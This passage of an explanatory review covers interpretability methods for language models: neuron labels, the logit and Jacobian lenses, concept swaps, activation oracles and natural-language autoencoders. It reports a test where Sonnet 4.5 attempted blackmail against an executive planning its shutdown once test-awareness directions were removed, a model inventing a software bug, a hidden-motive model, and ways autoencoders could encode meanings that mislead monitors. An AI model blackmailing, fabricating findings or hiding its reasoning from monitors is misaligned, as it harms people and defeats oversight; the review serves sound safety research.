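He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer had been interpretable. Using the same size and training data, but with changes to the architecture that had since become standard, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such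 as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, and much better than the reinterpretation of two old examples, but it does not settle the matter for language models, which have to handle a far larger range of concepts.

For features that nobody labelled in advance, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activation, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

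What these numbers mean depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages in general, to steam engines and to other technology of the period. He describes another neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and treats the later uses as offshoots of the first. That may describe the neuron's development fairly, but a rater in 2023 could reasonably have counted two jobs. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 90% may therefore come from the counting rule, and some from better tools and newer models. Even if the uses share a history, someone who takes this neuron's activity as a sign of "iy" will be wrong when it is responding to a text about home repairs.

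### Testing the labels in a language model

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. To test whether weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers the worry about inspecting only the strongest activations, because the weak ones contribute little to this model's predictions.

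Next they grouped each neuron's activations by the parts of the network that caused them and the parts that used the result. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues checked in several ways. Given only the description, a model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where the neuron fires. This test is lenient because a label that is too broad will usually pass. If the right label is "Colorado", "American states" will do nearly as well, since few random passages mention any state.

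The simulation test is stricter. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and then filled in the activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This measure improves on a plain correlation because it weights errors by how much they hurt the model. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new texts, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label that merely correlates with the real cause would be unlikely to produce such texts, but an incomplete label could. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Texts about Colorado would pass the test even if the label omitted tornadoes.

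All the sparsity figures come from one model. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with model size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

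The reply also points out that Goodfire's model has one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better way of ranking the neurons reduces that to 12%. Even if every label were correct, which these results don't test, a full account of one prediction in a large model could therefore involve a few hundred thousand labelled contributions.

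### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, start from the output. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it can only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

$$\Delta h = a(h)\,w$$

A neuron adds $a(h)w$, where the activation $a(h)$ depends on the context and the vector $w$ is fixed. The "John" neuron's activation is negative in the relevant cases, so it adds a positive multiple of $-w$, and a label for $w$ would be wrong. To find out what a vector stands for, researchers use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which scores each vocabulary token by how much the vector promotes saying it now or later. They then test their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

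In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same position. Many neurons could still have two uses, provided the context makes clear which one applies. For example, a neuron could add $w$ for one subject and $-w$ for a completely different one, but never both at the same position. The finding also depends on the J-lens, since a second concept isn't counted if the lens misses it.

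They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally stood for related concepts.

A useful label should let someone pick the right neuron for a task without any training examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested this by choosing neurons based on the passages that activated them, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

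### What the critics dispute

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

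Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker now, because he made it before the November papers reported their experiments. His second complaint and Hilton's are harder to answer. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to learn how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question. Hilton could therefore be right about how little anyone understands even if 90% of the labels are correct.

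The dispute also has limited bearing on superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons with several meanings don't prove superposition, because the features might be cleanly separated along directions other than those of individual neurons. Neurons with one meaning each would count against superposition among the neurons, but not in the residual stream. A layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the vectors its neurons write to the stream can't all be perpendicular. Researchers read most concept vectors from the stream, so they would still face interference between the neurons' vectors, along with everything that attention has added.

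## What does an activation say when it is read in the model's own vocabulary?

Labels for neurons and features come from a researcher or a second model, and either can get them wrong. A language model's vocabulary can also serve as a ready-made list of labels. Researchers can score activations from earlier layers using the token vectors from the model's last step. This gives a ranked list of words for any activation, even if nobody has collected examples of what it might represent.

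### The logit lens

The simplest such method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's last step to an intermediate activation:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the token vectors, "norm" rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final activation is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The formula ignores these additions, which are small close to the output. At earlier layers, the model still has to convert information from one direction to another. If layer 10 stores "spider" along one direction and layer 30 converts it to the direction for the token "spider", the logit lens will return unrelated words at layer 10.

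Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens ranks continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" highly. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure what the later layers do instead of ignoring it. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The final activation then changes at that position and at every later one, $t'$, by approximately

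$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how fast each entry of the final activation changes with each entry of the earlier one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of this table over both positions and over a thousand passages of text like the model's training data:

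$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{passages},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this average before applying the model's last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, and its dot product with an activation gives that token's score, apart from the rescaling. A J-lens vector works like a concept vector but needs no labelled examples. Researchers can also compare models in these coordinates, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports approximate agreement between language and vision models.

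On the Gemma prompt, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before it appears with the logit lens. The J-lens's advantage can be small, however. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which the model Minerva-7B ranked the true answer highly in its internal layers but did not give it. In the middle layers, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and a plain projection onto the vocabulary found 21. On the four extra prompts, the true answer ranked eighth or ninth with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the plain projection, so raising the cutoff from rank 10 to rank 25 would have removed the difference.

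### What the averaging does

On a single prompt, the derivative mixes a general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt requires the model to do with the concept. Suppose a researcher slightly strengthens a spider direction in three prompts and records how much the scores of three words rise:

| Question about the animal that spins webs | "spider" | "eight" | "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
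| How many legs does it have? | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| What is it called? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| What does it eat? | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In two of the three prompts, another word rises more than "spider", but "spider" has the highest average because it rises in all three. The method therefore relies on a concept consistently raising its own name across prompts. If a state mainly made the model write more formally, or raised a word in some contexts and lowered it in others, the average could be uninformative.

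An older method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the final answer without showing the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens can use anything in the activation that correlates with the answer, whereas the J-lens uses a derivative, which measures only what a change in the activation would cause.

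This contrast between prediction and causation is not always sharp. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem of the statistician Charles Stein to show that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting linear prediction. For the function $x^3$ and a standard Gaussian $x$, both are 3. If $x$ is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1.

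The theorem also treats the final state as a function of only one activation. In a transformer, the final state depends on other positions too, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. If an earlier sentence influences both the activation and the answer, a regression can wrongly attribute the sentence's effect to the activation, but a derivative will not.

Yan and colleagues also found that the linear approximation's errors in Qwen3-8B grow with distance from the output, which helps explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the derivatives' total size. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour, so "now or later" often means at the same position or very soon after.

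Using only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average number of places where the known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1, although it did not help with two-hop questions. This measure gives credit for a word appearing in many places and does not penalize false positives.

### Swapping a concept that the prompt never names

A model might complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris" in two steps, first identifying France and then recalling its capital. The example comes from Neel Nanda's review, published by Anthropic in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). If "France" ranks highly in a middle layer, the model may have taken this route, or the word may be present without affecting the answer. Researchers can test this by replacing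 France with another country in the activation and checking whether the answer becomes that country's capital.

The exchange works on the J-lens vectors for the two words, placed side by side in a table $V$:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds how much of each vector the activation contains while allowing for their overlap, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of France and 1 of China ends up with 1 of France and 5 of China, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. (An interchange, by contrast, would copy the replacement from another input.)

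Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. They repeated the procedure on 50 two-step questions, each time picking the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps made with logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often.

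They also tested whether one swap would work for different questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the ordinary swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept had scored weakly before the swap, as number words usually did. The model may handle small numbers by another route, or its working representation of "seven" may not match the vector for the token "seven".

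Gurnee and colleagues also made concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. They split each vector into a remainder and a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part usually explained only 10% to 15% of a vector's variance, but it affected the model's answers more than the remainder did. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the J-space readings for the concept fixed.

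### Could France and Paris just be similar?

Nanda considers two simpler explanations of a successful swap. The vectors for France and Paris may share a "Frenchness" direction. The model could then work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, and add the two together without using France as an intermediate step. Swapping France for China would still produce Beijing, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness. Or the vectors for France and Paris may simply have a high cosine similarity. If the cosine were 0.3, adding 5 units of France would also add 1.5 units in the direction of Paris.

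Under either explanation, swapping France should work about as well as swapping Paris, and at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier. Nanda regards this as good evidence against both explanations. However, when his group repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined, so Frenchness may be the right explanation for some questions.

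Other results are harder to attribute to similar vectors. In one experiment, Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and learned that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The readout at the end of the prompt favoured "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping these plans reversed the choice in both directions. The letter that "repeat" leads to depends on the previous choice, so "repeat" has no natural resemblance to "A". Nanda says he has basically no good alternative explanation.

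He is also impressed by a rhyming couplet in which replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light". The change to the earlier word suggests planning, but "morning" and "light" are related, so this example is weaker evidence.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) offer a more direct way to rule out the possibility that the swap itself supplied the answer. Their inputs describe who holds an object and where each person is. In one, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They copied an internal message from the second input into a model processing the first and asked where the football was. The model would answer "room" if the message had no effect, "kitchen" if it passed on the other input's answer, and "hospital" if it looked up Bill in its own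 input.

In small models built for this test, 97% of the answers were of the "hospital" kind. The champagne question has no such third answer, and "Beijing" could come from a fresh lookup or from information that came in with China. Telling these apart therefore depends heavily on comparing layers.

### Reading the list without intervening

In a safety investigation, researchers would often read the J-lens's top words without testing each one by intervention. Nanda expects this to produce many false positives, from errors in the lens and from people misinterpreting its output. An average derivative gives a noisy version of a concept's direction, and many concepts don't correspond to any single token. He considers the J-lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

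A blackmail test shows why confirmation is difficult. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

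They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda raises a more boring possibility that also fits the result. The intervention may have mainly stopped the model from writing such words in its reasoning, and their absence may then have changed what it did.

One reader who replied online to Nanda's review had tested whether the lens could detect when a Qwen2.5-7B model had silently followed a hint, using an analysis fixed in advance. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that used only word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the margin set beforehand. The test therefore doesn't establish that reading the activations worked better than counting words in the transcript.

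The reader also reported that the lens did not find hidden behaviour in controls that had none, describing its score of 0.591 on them as chance. But the interval for that score was 0.532 to 0.659, so if guessing scores 0.5, as it does on the usual scale, the lens may have been picking up something on the controls.

Even with a label for every token, researchers must decide which labels count as evidence of suspicion, and their choice also affects the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readings to predict when a model would emit a marker of evaluation awareness. With Anthropic's word list, the median score over four sets of prompts was 0.531, where 0.5 is guessing. An extended list raised the median to 0.717, but the individual scores ranged from 0.516 to 0.821.

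### The comparison with consciousness

The title of the J-lens paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it from a small shared store to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. When they replaced Spanish with French in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was working with a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This suggests that only some tasks depend on the J-space.

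Part of the resemblance follows from the method. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's later output, so it is unsurprising that the model can report what they represent, but the method did not guarantee that the model would also use them for reasoning. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, call the work a landmark. They also point out that a transformer largely lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity, and that researchers have yet to fully demonstrate the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace and very uncertain about whether language models have experiences.

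Hugging Face considers the evidence too weak to conclude that training has rediscovered the brain's workspace, and the result less sensational than the headlines about consciousness suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the findings do not show whether Claude feels anything. But it also describes Claude as having words "on its mind" and "privately noticing" tests, which makes it easy to conclude more than the experiments support. The swaps are evidence that later layers use certain directions, whether or not Claude experiences anything.

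### What a list of tokens leaves out

A word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-lens readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke lines. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know whether the early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

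Longer words may appear only as fragments, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis" or "black" for "blackmail". Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell whether it stands for photoperiodism or something else. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 whole words, using passages in which each word would come next. These vectors can detect "photosynthesis", but they sometimes show the final answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does, and a few words appear in many unrelated readouts.

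The list also doesn't show how its words are related. In one audit, "panic" appeared in the readout when Claude Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug after failing to find one. The word could refer to a reaction of the model's own, to how a character in its position would feel, or to a kernel panic, a type of system crash that was a plausible topic because the model was looking for a bug in an operating system's kernel.

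## Can a second model translate an activation into sentences?

A sentence can express relations that a list of words leaves out, such as who or what is panicking. To get sentences, researchers feed an activation from one language model, called the target, to a second, called the verbalizer, which describes the activation or answers questions about it.

The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target, often with extra training. A copy is convenient because its layers already work with the same kind of vectors. But it has also learned nearly everything the target has, so it may give a correct answer that did not come from the activation.

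### From prompts to trained readers

The simplest method, *Patchscopes* (2024), needs no training. Researchers record an activation while the target model processes a text. They then run the model on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replace one of its activations with the recorded one. If the text was about the Eiffel Tower, the model should continue with "Paris". The researcher chooses which position and layer to copy from and to. The logit lens is a special case that copies the activation straight to the last layer.

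A model that has only processed text may handle a transplanted activation badly. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, therefore trains the verbalizer on activations. Barez and colleagues explain that another language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, for example by telling it to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about that attribute. Researchers record the target's activations on the prompt and train the verbalizer to answer the question from them.

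Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and an exercise in predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. They call the resulting verbalizers activation oracles. An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the target's activation $h$ enters by addition to the oracle's own activation $r$ at a placeholder:

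$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $h$ is (0, 2), the result is (3, 9). An $h$ of (0, 20) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

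### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks of asking, and its training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both requirements. Their method, which Anthropic published in May, resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is a short English text instead of a list of feature strengths. A verbalizer $V$ writes a description $z$ of the activation $h$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Training minimises the average squared error:

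$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to closer copies. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

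Always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

Untrained copies of the target produce nonsense in these roles, so both models first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of various texts. This typically brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raises it to 0.6–0.8. To get the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when the text breaks off. The finished verbalizer can sound as if it is reporting thoughts, and some of that tone therefore comes from Opus. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

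A verbalizer that scores 0.6 to 0.8 could be getting much of that score by quoting recent text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last twelve tokens of the original text, with no description, and it scored 0.64. The comparison is rough because the autoencoders that scored 0.6 to 0.8 were built for other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do find some quoting, but they point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a long input in full.

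Small omissions also barely change the score. If a suspicion of being tested accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by only about 0.01.

### Where does a correct answer come from?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether verbalizers reveal anything about the target model that a researcher couldn't get by reading the input. They call information about a model privileged if it is available from the model's internal states but not from prompting it. If a verbalizer receives an activation from a text about Alice and correctly names her country, it may have read the country from the activation, or it may have recovered only the name "Alice" and supplied the country from what it learned in training.

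The first test used questions from earlier evaluations, such as what currency a country uses or what sport an athlete plays. On Llama 3, the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. A copy of Llama 3 that received the input text and the question, but no activations, also averaged 0.64. On a second model, Ministral, the text-only copy did best, averaging 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes did worst on both models even though it got one attempt per layer and a single success counted as correct.

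The verbalizers may still have used the activations, but these questions can't test whether they did. Li and colleagues then trained an inversion model to rebuild the input text from activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama 3 answer the questions from the rebuilt text. When the inversion model received activations from every position at one layer, Llama 3's accuracy again averaged 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by text inversion, that is, by recovering the input and answering from it.

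Their third test gave the two models different knowledge. They invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained the target, the verbalizer or both on biographies of them. A verbalizer that reports what the target has learned should succeed only if the target has learned it. These are the average accuracies over six attributes:

| Models trained on the biographies | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
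|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The verbalizers did no better when the target model had learned the facts than when it hadn't, which is strong evidence that their correct answers came from their own training.

The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence, because a verbalizer can hardly name an invented dish that wasn't in its training data. A fairer version used real foods and countries but shuffled them, so that an Italian-sounding name no longer went with pasta. The trained verbalizer then scored at most 0.08 on any attribute, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. The target's activations may also have contained little information about the attributes, since a linear probe on them averaged only 0.25 when both models had learned the biographies.

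Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with full training, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. Most answers were still wrong, but the oracles had never seen these facts, so they did get some knowledge from the activations.

The secret-word test answers Li and colleagues more clearly. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran it with twenty words and used the same prompts for every word, so an oracle without activations could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when they wrote their answers freely. Neither an oracle's own knowledge nor a perfect copy of the prompt could explain that accuracy.

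Natural language autoencoders pass a similar test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to fine-tuned copies of their target models. The verbalizers had not been trained on these copies, but their descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. However, fine-tuning a model on one secret may leave an unusually clear trace, so ordinary thoughts could be much harder to read.

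Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B more ordinary tasks, asking it to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It got the text in some trials and an autoencoder's descriptions in others. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Li and colleagues found the opposite with their text-only baseline. By their definition, the information in Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions is privileged, at least as far as those 32 wordings can establish. The descriptions do not give humans much new information, however, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

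Better training questions might also discourage text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part, using activations from the first. These questions are meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but answerable from its activations.

### Fluent descriptions with false details

Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes hidden in exact wording or order. It doesn't address Li's objection, because an accurate English summary of the input would keep its meaning in translation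 just as well.

Nor can reconstruction guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a simple argument. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible relabelling of texts, for example one that swaps "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies $\sigma$ and the reconstructor undoes it first, then

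$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V) = R\circ V$$

The reconstruction is identical, but a human reader is now misled. Even the French translation wouldn't expose the swap if the reconstructor applied it to the meanings of words rather than their spellings.

Training starts from ordinary English, which makes a wholesale swap unlikely, but the descriptions used at the start can themselves be wrong. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an autoencoder on implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, but only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

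A more common problem is confabulation, in which a verbalizer makes specific false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the input. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training.

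They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. An explanation that names the wrong chronicle can still help the reconstructor find the region of activation space for Korean court history. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence may be enough to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately and compares the original reconstructor with independent ones.

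Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs. They ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. But this check and the claim-by-claim check both use facts about the input, so they measure how well the verbalizer describes the text. Li and colleagues already grant that it can do this. Nobody can score claims about the model's plans in the same way.

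Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy substantially by adding a reward for true claims during the last 50 training steps, but when they applied such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that performance on some tasks fell after the first 100 steps while reconstruction kept improving, so descriptions can become less useful even as their reconstruction score rises.

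Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list in which the others had one or two details changed. It scored 0.615 when it read the autoencoder's description of an activation from Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.563 when it read a description from a different conversation. The correct description closed only 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score. The correct description closed about 25% of the gap for Gemma-3-12B, while the transcript itself closed over 90%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at conveying its details.

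In a further test, readers used the verbalizer's descriptions to judge whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A verbalizer would be most useful for questions like this, which can't be answered from the transcript. A linear probe found information about the hint's effect in the activations, but readers recovered little of it from the descriptions, which never mentioned the hint.

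### Editing the description

If a description captures something the target model uses, editing the description should change the target's output predictably. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break mentions a rabbit, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. About half the attempts succeeded, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

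This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer decoded a plan from the activation. Anyone could guess "rabbit" from a line about carrots and "grab it", and the edit would introduce "mouse" even if the original description had been such a guess.

In a second experiment, researchers asked Opus for an odd number while a system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit contains no number, so it can't work just by promoting the output word. But the reward rule was in the prompt, where a text inverter could find it. The result also depended on the sampling settings and did not replicate through Anthropic's public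 interface.

An accidental case is more persuasive on Li's question. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such prompt, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. Copying the English input could not have produced the references to Russian. A verbalizer with similar training might have recovered the prompt and made the same odd inference from it, but it would still have pointed to a real fault in the target.

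The same ambiguity affects an auditing test in which AI agents had to find the hidden motive of a modified Claude Haiku 3.5. Agents with the autoencoder could find it without access to the model's training data. Some descriptions named an invented Oxford study that the modified model had learned about, but the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so it had learned about the study too. This matters little if an auditor only wants to know what the model has learned, but it seriously weakens the claim that one particular activation represents the study.

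### Measuring awareness of being tested

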